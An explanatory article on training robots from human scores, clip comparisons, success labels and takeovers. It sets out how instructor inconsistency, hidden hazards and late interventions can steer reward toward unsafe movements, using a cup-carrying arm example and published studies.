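# Safety of robots trained on human feedback: instructor error and independent safety checks

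## How robots learn from human scores, labels and interventions

In robot learning from human feedback, people shape a robot's behaviour by reacting to what it does. These people, called instructors, may press a button for good or bad, pick the better of two video clips, mark an attempt as a success or a failure, or take the controls when a movement looks wrong. A learning algorithm turns these reactions into numbers and adjusts the robot to earn higher numbers. This approach suits tasks that a person can recognise as well done but would struggle to specify in code, such as folding a shirt or threading a belt over two pulleys.

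### States, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. Suppose a robot arm must carry a full cup across a table to a tray while a person sits at the table with one hand resting close to the straight line between cup and tray.

The *state*, $s$, is the information the robot has at one moment, such as camera images, joint angles and the position of the gripper. The *action*, $a$, is the movement command it issues next. Robots often issue ten or more commands a second. The *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$, is the learned rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, $r$, a single number. For example, a robot arm might get 1 when a cup stands on a tray and 0 otherwise.

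Training aims at the total reward over an attempt, which most methods discount so that early rewards count for more than late ones. The *discounted return* is

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

where $H$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, an arm that takes the straight line and arrives at step 50 earns $0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$. An arm that swings wide of the hand and arrives at step 80 earns about 0.45. The straight line pays better, and the reward contains nothing about the hand.

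The *value* of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the robot's average return from that state if it keeps following its policy. The *action value*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is its average return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does there on average. If a robot arm's average return from some position is 0.50 under its current policy, and would be 0.55 if it first turned left, turning left has an advantage of 0.05.

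### Scoring behaviour as it happens

In evaluative feedback, the instructor judges the robot while it moves. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER, an algorithm for learning from this feedback, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The instructor presses a button to approve or disapprove, and the algorithm fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the score this instructor would give to action $a$ in state $s$. Later versions fit $\hat H$ by reducing the squared difference $(\hat H(s,a)-f)^2$ between the predicted score and the actual score $f$. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted score.

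In TAMER, Knox and Stone assume that a person who presses "good" has already thought about where the action leads. The robot therefore learns to predict the person's score for each action and does not add up future scores. It skips the update when the instructor gives no score, because the instructor may have looked away, so a near miss that nobody notices adds nothing to the training data.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal tested TAMER on a physical wheeled robot named Nexi. The instructor scored it with a hand-held remote whose buttons sent +1 and −1. People react late, so the software spread each score over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. If the cup-carrying arm worked this way, a −1 as it drifted toward the hand would lower $\hat H$ for "keep going straight with a hand ahead", and enough such presses would give another action the highest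 $\hat H$. Nexi's remote also had a button that made the robot stand still and switched training off, so the instructor could prevent a collision. Pressing it sent no score and left the learned function unchanged.

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) restricts feedback to two values, good and bad, because finer scores require an instructor to understand the task well and rate it quantitatively, which people find hard.

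A different reading of the same button presses underlies COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built after an online experiment. Participants trained a virtual dog and scored its steps from −50 to 50. The dog took the same first step on a mediocre route in every group's final round. People who had watched it behave badly before gave that step 9.8 on average, and people who had already seen it take the mediocre route gave −18.3. They were scoring the dog against what they had come to expect of it, which is close to the definition of advantage. COACH accordingly uses the score in the place where a standard algorithm would put an estimated advantage:

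$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size and $f$ is the score. The gradient term is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely, so a score of +1 makes the action more likely, −1 less likely, and 0 changes nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies the rule to deep neural networks with scores of −1, 0 and 1. The designers have to guess the instructor's reaction time. The guess was about 0.2 seconds in the original system and just over a second in the later one.

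How a robot interprets human scores affects what it learns from them. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still whenever it saw a ball, giving it many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for that, and it drove off. TAMER had predicted a higher score than +1 for staying still, so the single reward lowered its prediction. Under COACH, any positive score strengthens the behaviour. An instructor who presses "good" cannot tell from the button whether the robot will become more or less likely to repeat what it just did.

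### Choosing between two clips

Instructors can also compare examples of a robot's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The robots were all in a physics simulator, and the study also used a set of Atari games. Contractors could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare, and the software discarded the pairs they judged impossible to compare.

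The learner here receives no score, only a choice, and has to work back to a score that would explain it. A neural network, the reward model $\hat r$, assigns a number to each moment of a clip. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests, converts the two totals into a probability that the person prefers clip 1, $\sigma^1$, to clip 2, $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)} .$$

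Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the loss

$$-\sum\left(\mu_1\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu_2\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\right),$$

summed over all recorded pairs, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if clip 2, and one half each for a tie. Say the reward model gives one cup-carrying clip a total of 2 and the other a total of 1. The formula puts the chance that the instructor prefers the first at 73%. If the instructor does, the loss is 0.31. If the instructor picks the other, it is 1.31, and the next update moves the two totals toward each other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and limits the damage from one careless click.

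The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability. Suppose the arm bumps the person's hand in one clip and grazes it in the other. The instructor can't reject both clips, so they pick the graze, and the reward model learns only that grazing is better than bumping.

### Labelling attempts as successes

Much current work on physical arms uses a simpler signal, which is whether the task is complete. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. An operator first spends a few minutes steering the arm by remote control to collect labelled examples, about 200 of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. These are used to train a success classifier, a network that predicts from the current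 camera images whether the task is complete. Its accuracy on test data typically exceeds 95%. During training, the policy receives a reward of 1 when the classifier classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise.

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, use the same arrangement at NVIDIA for industrial assembly. Their classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 only when that number is above 0.85. A high threshold lets through fewer false successes but misses some real ones.

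HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in every reported trial after practice that took one to two and a half hours for most tasks. Policies that only imitated a comparable amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7%. These figures and the classifier both measure only whether the task was completed. For the cup, the positive examples would be images of a cup standing on a tray, which look the same whether the arm went around the hand or hit it.

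### Why a model stands in for the instructor

COACH learns only while a person is scoring. This is enough for a TurtleBot, which learned each of five behaviours in under two minutes, but it fails for tasks that need long practice. Christiano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could practically watch. Their instructors spent between 30 minutes and five hours judging less than 1% of the robot's interactions, and a reward model trained on those judgements scored the rest.

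A person who presses the wrong button corrupts one data point, but a reward model that misjudges a situation gives the same wrong reward each time the robot comes back to it, and a policy that seeks reward will come back. At ten commands a second, an hour of practice gives a success classifier 36,000 images to judge. An error rate of 5% would produce 1,800 wrong rewards. These would probably be clustered, because one misleading camera angle repeated across attempts could cause most of them. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples where they find false positives or false negatives, and Christiano and colleagues keep asking for new comparisons as the behaviour changes, but both remedies depend on a person noticing the problem.

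### Taking over

An intervention differs from a score or label because the instructor acts in the robot's place. In HIL-SERL, the operator holds a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm in three dimensions, and can take control at any step. The robot then executes the operator's action instead of its own.

The operator's correction comes with no score. The software keeps two stores of experience, one for human demonstrations and one for the robot's practice, and draws half of each training batch from each. It saves the operator's movements in both stores and the robot's own movements only in the practice store, so corrections appear more often in training and carry extra weight. The reward still comes from the success classifier, so the steps leading up to the takeover, when the cup was heading for somebody's hand, earn 0, the same as harmless steps before the cup has arrived.

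In PAKT, the policy pauses while operators push the arm along a better path by hand. They may step in when behaviour is "unsafe or suboptimal". The system logs the observation, action and reward for each step, but not which of the two reasons applied, so a correction that protects someone's hand produces the same type of record as one that speeds up a slow insertion. Corrections of this sort remain routine. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026), for example, trains an industrial arm on five tasks from 20 demonstrations each, then has it practise while a person corrects it with a SpaceMouse.

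### All the signals in one large system

The company Physical Intelligence combines success labels and interventions at a larger scale. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that runs in a cycle to train a vision-language-action model, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert who can take over, and each attempt gets a label for success or failure.
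2. The label fixes the rewards. Every step costs −1, the last step of a success earns 0, and the last step of a failure earns $-C_{\text{fail}}$, a large penalty. RECAP does not discount, so the return of a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction.
4. The software estimates the advantage of each recorded action and attaches the words "Advantage: positive" if it clears a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it does not. The policy trains on all of the data with these tags, and at work it runs with the positive tag.

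Human corrections always get the positive tag, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they concede that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

RECAP roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks and more than doubled successes per hour. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The paper lists the system's reliance on human labels, interventions and resets as a limitation. The reward in one of the more capable publicly described robot systems therefore still comes from the instructor's judgement.

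### Two questions and one number

Whether an attempt succeeded and whether it was dangerous are separate questions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists maintained task performance and safety separately among the things to assess. It warns that the two can diverge, because fewer interventions save money but withholding a necessary one can undermine safety. The reward formulas in HIL-SERL, PAKT and RECAP have no term for danger. The four examples below, with invented step counts, show ways the cup could travel if the instructor labels only whether it arrived.

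| Attempt | Job done? | Dangerous? | Return with a 0/1 success reward, $\gamma=0.99$ | Return under RECAP's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around the hand, arrives at step 80 | Yes | No | 0.45 | −80 |
| Brushes the fingers, arrives at step 50 | Yes | Yes | 0.61 | −50 |
| Waits for the hand to move, time runs out at step 200 | No | No | 0 | −200 − $C_{\text{fail}}$ |
| Strikes the hand and drops the cup at step 30 | No | Yes | 0 | −30 − $C_{\text{fail}}$ |

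The attempt that brushes the fingers ranks first in both columns. Under RECAP's formula, the arm that waited ranks last, below the one that hit someone, because it spent more steps on a failed attempt. RECAP rescales its values to between −1 and 0, which can shrink that gap but would not reverse it.

An instructor can refuse to call a dangerous delivery a success. Amin and colleagues do something similar for espresso, counting an attempt as a failure if the robot spills the coffee or drops the filter holder, even if it makes the drink. For their evaluations, raters judge each attempt on several qualities, and the researchers merge the answers into one success label. Labeling dangerous deliveries as failures helps with the second row of the table, which would fall to 0 in one column and −50 − $C_{\text{fail}}$ in the other. But then brushing the fingers, striking the hand and waiting for it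 to move all count as failures, so the learner has no way to learn that waiting was right.

Training a robot on separate signals for task performance and safety is technically easy. Arakawa and colleagues already train one function for the task's reward and another for the person's feedback, then add them with adjustable weights when the robot picks an action. Their aim was to speed up learning in simulated mazes, and the weight on the person's feedback fades to zero during training. A safety signal would have to keep its weight, and somebody would have to judge safety separately from task performance, with that judgment expressed as a cost or a limit the policy may not cross.

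## Inconsistent scores within and between instructors

An instructor may score the same robot movement differently on a second viewing, and two instructors may disagree about it. The methods described so far treat most scores and labels as correct, so these differences affect the reward. Random differences largely cancel out over many scores, but errors that recur in the same situation remain, including those caused by a hazard that instructors cannot see.

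### Scoring the same clips twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues, in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, measured this inconsistency with 90 online crowdworkers. The task was easy to judge. A robot arm moved its gripper toward a green button in steps of four to five centimetres and pressed it. Each participant watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one action, and scored every clip after watching it, so slow reactions did not affect the scores. Half of the participants rated the actions "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a number from 0 to 10.

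The second 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order, and nobody told the participants. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition. The table shows how often people gave the same clip the same score. The last column shows the agreement that random answers would produce.

| Type of score | Self-agreement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
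| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

People who gave numerical scores rarely repeated them exactly, but their scores were usually close. If scores within two points of each other count as matching, the difference between the two groups disappears.

Participants' scoring also changed between the two sessions. For 74 of the 90, the average score moved by more than 0.5 on the numerical scale or 0.05 for good/bad answers, and 48 of those 74 became more generous. The change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 people who answered good or bad and 27 of the 45 who gave numbers. The robot behaved identically in both sessions, so the change came from the participants, and it happened in only about half an hour.

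Scores varied even more between participants. Yu and colleagues compared each participant's scores with those of the 44 others in the same group. On average, a participant who rated clips as good or bad differed significantly from 58% of the others, and a participant who gave numbers differed from 84%. The test compares the overall distribution of people's scores, not whether they agreed about a particular clip. Some of the disagreement is therefore due to some people scoring more generously, so that one person's 8 means the same as another's 6.

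Instructors' scores also depend on the question they are asked. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), Yu, Fang and colleagues showed people videos of a robot making tea. One group of 18 scored the robot's behaviour from 0 to 100, and another group of 18 estimated what percentage of the task was complete. In one video, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it. At the last step, the behaviour scores averaged 91, close to the 95 for a perfect run, because people were judging the latest movement. The progress estimates averaged 23. Across the four flawed videos, progress estimates also varied less from person to person than behaviour scores did, although the evidence for this was weak in two of them.

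The instructors agreed more closely when they judged progress than when they gave scores, but progress ratings have a drawback for safety because they may not reflect careless handling. In another video, the robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it carefully, then finished the job. Progress at the end averaged 89, about the same as for the perfect run, while the scores fell to 63.

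### Correcting for personal scales

Yu and colleagues built a filter called STEADY to make numerical scores more usable. It takes an instructor's first 20 scores and splits them at their average into a positive group and a negative group. It then adds each later score to whichever group leaves the two groups further apart, and gives more weight to scores at the far end of their group than to those near the border. A 7 from an instructor who mostly gives 9s can therefore count as mild disapproval.

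To test STEADY, the researchers trained a separate TAMER model on each participant's scores and ran every model ten times on the physical robot. The best possible return was 14 and the worst was −50. Models trained with STEADY had average returns 4.2 points higher than models trained on good/bad labels and 5.1 points higher than models trained on the unprocessed scores.

This is a real gain, and it came from ordinary people's scores. But the returns in this test measured only whether the gripper approached and pressed the button, so the gain is in task performance. STEADY also relies only on the scores. If an instructor gives a movement a 9 because they couldn't see that it passed a centimetre from somebody's hand, STEADY groups it with the other 9s.

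### From agreement to accuracy

Self-agreement doesn't tell us how often people were right, but we can estimate that with some assumptions. Suppose that each good/bad label is correct with the same probability $a$, whether the right answer is good or bad, and that errors in the two sessions are independent. The two labels match if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.763,\qquad a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.763)-1}}{2}\approx 0.86 .$$

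An accuracy of 86% leaves about one label in seven wrong. Voting helps a great deal here. If three such instructors label a clip independently, the majority is right with probability

$$a^3+3a^2(1-a)\approx 0.95 .$$

Five votes bring this to 98%, and eleven to 99.8%.

The same 76.3% agreement also fits a very different group of instructors. Suppose they are always right about 52.6% of the clips and guess on the rest, where their answers match half the time. Their accuracy is then only 76.3%. If they all guess on the same clips, taking the majority of three votes will not improve it, because the majority of three guesses is still right only half the time.

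High agreement can also hide errors that a person repeats. Someone who presses "good" for every clip agrees with themselves 100% of the time. The 86% figure is therefore more an optimistic estimate than a measurement, and the study gives no way to tell how many of the matching labels were wrong both times.

### Errors that more votes cannot remove

Statisticians call an error random if it differs from one judgement to the next, as when a finger slips, and systematic if it pushes judgements of the same situation in the same direction, as when a camera's view is blocked.

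In a hypothetical test of the robot arm from the previous section, which carries a cup past a person's hand, instructors label 100 clips filmed by a single camera. In five clips the arm brushes the hand on the side hidden from the camera, and every instructor labels those clips "good". On the other 95, each instructor is right 86% of the time, with independent errors. Taking the majority of three votes per clip gives an overall accuracy of about 90%, and eleven votes give just under 95%. Even a thousand votes would not get past 95%, and all remaining errors would be contacts with the hand. The labels for those contacts would also look unusually reliable, because they would be unanimous.

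Voting can even make things worse when each instructor is more likely than not to misjudge a situation. If each instructor recognises a certain type of dangerous movement 40% of the time, a majority of three recognises it 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 25%. The instructors then need different information, such as a second camera angle or a reading from a contact sensor, rather than more people looking at the same screen.

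### Why the same movement earns different scores

Instructors change their scores partly because they judge the robot against what they expect of it, as the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues showed. COACH allows for this, but a reward model that treats a score as a fixed property of the movement does not. If the arm hits the hand in most early attempts, an instructor may give the first light graze +1 because it is an improvement, then give the same graze −1 weeks later. A model trained on both scores will learn that a graze is neutral.

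Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people compare two clips partly by imagining what the robot would do next. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that steers perfectly. An instructor who overestimates the car's steering will prefer the clip of the short road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the cliff.

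The researchers tested the idea on people with videos of a simulated car. One group first watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. All participants then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one drive was faster and the other more cautious. The researchers analysed 46 people per group and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen the good driving. The effect was small (a Cliff's delta of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation), and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video.

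The effect is small but could reduce safety, because an instructor who has just watched a robot perform well becomes more willing to approve a risky shortcut. That approval is reasonable only if the robot can perform that well every time.

Dandekar and colleagues also simulated the consequences in a grid world, a board of squares with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent sometimes moved at random, as a robot with imprecise motors might. When it moved at random half the time and the simulated instructor knew this, the average return was −7.4. The return fell to −8.5 when the instructor assumed perfect control, and to −10.9 when the instructor assumed an error rate of 10%. The agents had learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. However, when the true error rate was 10%, an instructor who wrongly assumed perfect control produced the best results.

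In their mathematical analysis, if the instructor misjudges the value of a single action in a single state by $\delta$, the trained policy can lose up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is 100 times the misjudgement. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes a simple policy that follows every stated preference exactly.

The robot's mistakes also change the kind of feedback that people give. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), 62 people watched videos of a robot arm preparing a salad. Some attempts succeeded, and in others the arm missed a cup, spilled onions or poured dishwasher pods into the bowl. One group of 32 could rate part of the video as good or bad, or tell the robot which way to move. They tended to rate the successes and give instructions after errors. A system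 that stores only the ratings will therefore underrepresent failures in its data.

The error with the dishwasher pods was an exception. Participants rated it the most severe, and they used a plain "bad" for it more often than for the other errors. One participant explained that the robot was missing a concept, which movement instructions could not teach. The most dangerous mistake in the study therefore often produced one of the least informative signals. In the other group, 30 people typed free comments, and a few responded to a failed grasp with encouragement such as "you'll get it next time". Software that treats encouragement as approval would reinforce the failure.

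These were short online sessions with recorded videos. An instructor who stands next to a moving arm for several weeks may behave differently.

### What wrong labels do to learning

Good/bad feedback carries no information if half of the labels are wrong at random. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, measured how lower error rates affect learning speed, using a simulated teacher and two simulated tasks. The table gives the number of steps within which 99% of training runs had mastered the task.

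| Wrong labels | Sorting objects | Navigating a maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | never | never |

A short calculation explains most of this pattern. If "good" counts as +1, "bad" counts as −1, and a fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong, the average label for a good action is $1-2p$. This is 0.8 at 10% errors, 0.4 at 30% and 0 at 50%. The number of labels needed to tell this average from zero grows roughly with $1/(1-2p)^2$. Compared with error-free labels, that means 1.6 times as many at 10% errors and about 6 times as many at 30%. The simulated robot slowed down somewhat more than that. For the 14% error rate estimated from the crowdworkers, the formula gives 1.9, so random errors at that rate would roughly double the number of labels needed but would not prevent the robot from learning.

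Comparisons between clips have similar problems. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced simulated imperfect teachers that researchers still use to test learning methods. Each teacher starts from a known reward function and departs from it in one way. One flips 10% of its answers at random, and another chooses with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs most often when two clips are nearly equal. A third skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and a fourth calls similar clips equal. A short-sighted teacher gives each step in a clip 10% less weight than the next, so a collision 30 steps before the end counts only 4% as much as one at the end.

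Lee and colleagues tried two leading methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Both methods did fairly well with teachers that never gave a wrong answer, even if those teachers skipped pairs or declared ties. The methods often did poorly with the two teachers whose answers could be wrong at random.

Real people can disagree with a reward function far more than these teachers do. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human choices with the official reward on two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The choices contradicted the reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in the other, while random clicking would contradict it in about 50%. The 60% rate suggests that people were consistently judging something other than what the reward measured. The comparison cannot show whether the human choices or the reward were the better guide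 to good behaviour.

### Methods that tolerate wrong labels

An obvious reply is that better algorithms can detect and discount bad labels. A well-developed example is R³M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. It adds a correction term $\delta_i$ for every recorded comparison to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{winner}\succ\text{loser})=\sigma\big(\hat r(\text{winner})-\hat r(\text{loser})+\delta_i\big),$$

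where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts a difference in reward into a probability. Training charges a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for every correction, so most of them stay at zero if the labels fit the reward model well. A label that clashes with the rest gets a large correction, which explains it away.

Suppose the reward model rates a clean pass around the hand 3 points above a graze, and an instructor picks the graze. The standard method gives this choice a probability of 5%, so the label has a weight of 0.95 out of a possible 1 in the update to the reward model. With $\lambda=0.1$, R³M raises the correction until the probability reaches 90%, which cuts the weight to 0.1 and limits the effect of one careless click.

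Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated walking and running robots with computer-generated labels. They report returns as a fraction of what training on the true reward achieves. With a moderate level of noise concentrated on comparisons between nearly equal options, R³M raised the return from 0.67 to 0.85 on a four-legged robot and from 0.41 to 0.65 on a one-legged hopper. It beat the standard method in every setting except one with few wrong labels.

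The results were much weaker when the researchers reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons, those with the largest true difference between the clips. At the highest setting, with a quarter of the labels reversed, R³M scored only 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16 on the three robots. It still did better than the standard method, but none of these robots learned its task well. This test comes closest to the safety problem, since the difference between a clean pass and a blow to the hand ought to be large.

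R³M has a mathematical guarantee that holds even if the wrong labels are arbitrary or malicious, provided they are rare. The error bound contains the term $4s/n$, where $s$ is the number of wrong labels and $n$ is the total number of labels. If the share of wrong labels falls toward zero as the dataset grows, so does this term. But if the camera hides a contact in 2% of clips and the instructors mislabel those clips, $s/n$ stays at 2% no matter how much data they provide. The bound also weights each error by how often the situation occurs in the data, so a large error about a rare situation hardly affects it.

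R³M can also create a safety problem because it identifies a wrong label by its conflict with the other labels. If nine out of ten instructors miss the graze and prefer that clip because it is faster, the algorithm will discount the tenth instructor's label as an outlier, even though only that instructor saw what happened. Bukharin and colleagues themselves describe an untrained annotator who prefers a household robot's efficient behaviour even though it could damage property or compromise safety. If most annotators share this preference, their labels will not look like outliers.

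*RIME* (2024), another noise-tolerant method, uses B-Pref-style scripted teachers, including one that flips answers at random. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same kinds of noise to good/bad labels, including random flips of 10% and 20%. These tests show whether a method can withstand slips and short attention spans, but they do not include a teacher who consistently misses one type of hazard.

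Wrong labels also affect models that learn about danger directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) presents a method that uses comparisons between clips to learn a safety cost, a measure of danger kept separate from the reward. The researchers flipped some labels and measured the distance between the learned costs and the true ones. In a simulated robot navigation task, the distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5 with 5% wrong labels and 36.8 with 10%. At 30% it reached 82.8, slightly worse than the standard method's 79.6. In a simulated driving task, 10% wrong labels raised the distance only from 5.9 to 7.3. A separate safety signal therefore also needs accurate labels, though the effect of wrong ones depends heavily on the task.

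### Rare hazards and average accuracy

Researchers usually summarise label quality as the share of labels that are correct, but this figure can be very misleading when dangers are rare. Suppose instructors label 10,000 clips of the cup-carrying arm as safe or dangerous, and the arm comes dangerously close to the hand in 100 of them. Each instructor correctly labels 20% of the dangerous clips and 99% of the safe ones. The table uses these invented rates to compare several ways of combining the instructors' labels.

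| Labelling rule | Dangerous clips caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every clip safe | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| One instructor | 20 | 99 | 98.2% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 10 | 3 | 99.1% |
| Any one of three, independent errors | 49 | 294 | 96.5% |
| Any one of three, all missing the same hazards | 20 | 294 | 96.3% |

A single instructor is 98.2% accurate but misses 80 of the 100 dangerous clips. A majority vote halves the number of hazards caught, even though it raises accuracy to 99.1%. Treating a clip as dangerous if any instructor flags it catches the most hazards, but is less accurate than calling every clip safe. This rule loses its advantage if all three instructors miss the same hazards.

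With majority labels, 90 of the 100 dangerous clips would be marked as safe. A reward model trained on these labels could match them almost perfectly on a held-out test set and still rate most close passes as safe.

To find out whether instructors notice a hazard, researchers have to count how often the instructors catch it in clips known to contain it. If an instructor catches all 59 examples of a hazard, we can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in twenty of that kind. If one ordinary clip in a hundred contains the hazard, finding 59 would mean searching about 5,900 clips with a more reliable method than the instructors' own labels. Staging the hazard, for example with a dummy hand, is likely to be faster.

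## Late, missed and misread interventions

When instructors take over from a robot, they demonstrate a corrected movement and signal that something looked wrong at that moment. HIL-SERL trains on the corrected movement. Other methods also train on the timing of the takeover, so their results depend on when the instructor reacts.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) went furthest by making takeovers the only reward. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0, with no success classifier. They reason that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision gives a poor driving lesson, but the braking still shows that the car should not have got there. On a real arm, RLIF reached 100% success after 20 minutes at fitting a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance, and 95% success at unfolding a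 cloth.

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an older method, sorts behaviour in a similar way. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), EIL treats states without a takeover as good and reinforces them, and treats states as bad starting shortly before a takeover. Bıyık states this principle in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*: "the absence of intervention becomes implicit positive feedback".

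These methods assume that the takeover comes at the right moment and that silence means approval. The second assumption looks doubtful even in Bıyık's own model of when people step in. In simplified form, the probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover})=\Phi\big(Q(s,a_{\text{person}})-Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})-c\big),$$

where $a_{\text{person}}$ is what the person would do, $a_{\text{robot}}$ is what they expect the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the person's action is better by 1 and intervening costs 2, they take over only 16% of the time. In the other 84% they stay silent about a movement they would have done differently. Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* (2025), which trains robots with this model, assumes that people know accurately what the robot will do next. It also ignores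 their habit of waiting to see whether a mistake sorts itself out.

### The same mistake, stopped at different moments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how consistently people time their takeovers. They collected 100 videos of $\pi_0$, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, at 30 frames a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100.

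An arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels about 17 cm in 10 frames and about 1.7 m in 100. Even 17 cm is often more than the gap between a gripper and a nearby hand. The frame counts measure variation between viewings of the same video, so they don't show how late the operators were. The study was also small, with only two operators, and because they watched recordings, they could not feel the robot's movements or worry about breaking it.

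Suppose the cup-carrying arm wrongly turns toward a hand 30 cm away. It moves at 0.5 m/s and receives ten commands a second. The table shows which command RLIF would penalise, depending on when the instructor takes over.

| Time from wrong turn to takeover | Distance travelled | Position of the gripper | Command that earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 frames (0.1 s) | 5 cm | 25 cm before the hand | The wrong turn |
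| 10 frames (0.33 s) | 17 cm | 13 cm before the hand | Continuing toward the hand |
| 30 frames (1 s) | 50 cm | 20 cm past the hand | Moving away from the hand |
| 100 frames (3.3 s) | 1.7 m | At the tray | Lowering the cup |

Reinforcement learning can assign part of a penalty to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, the value used in GAINS, a takeover after one second lowers the estimated value of the wrong turn by about 0.76 and that of moving away from the hand by the full 1. If takeovers reliably follow the wrong turn, training will eventually link the penalty to it, because attempts without the turn are not penalized. Erratic timing makes this slower and less certain. TAMER spreads a score over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, which would cover a delay of 10 frames but neither of the longer ones.

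### Late takeovers teach recovery

Delay also harms learning in robots that copy the instructor's corrections. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the instructor steps in just before the crash, the robot learns to swerve away from trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

They tested this on a simulated humanoid, with a program as the instructor so that they could control the delay. Three training sets of equal size differed only in how long the program waited. From the shortest delay to the longest, the average reward fell from 4,165 to 3,343, and runs ended early roughly three times as often.

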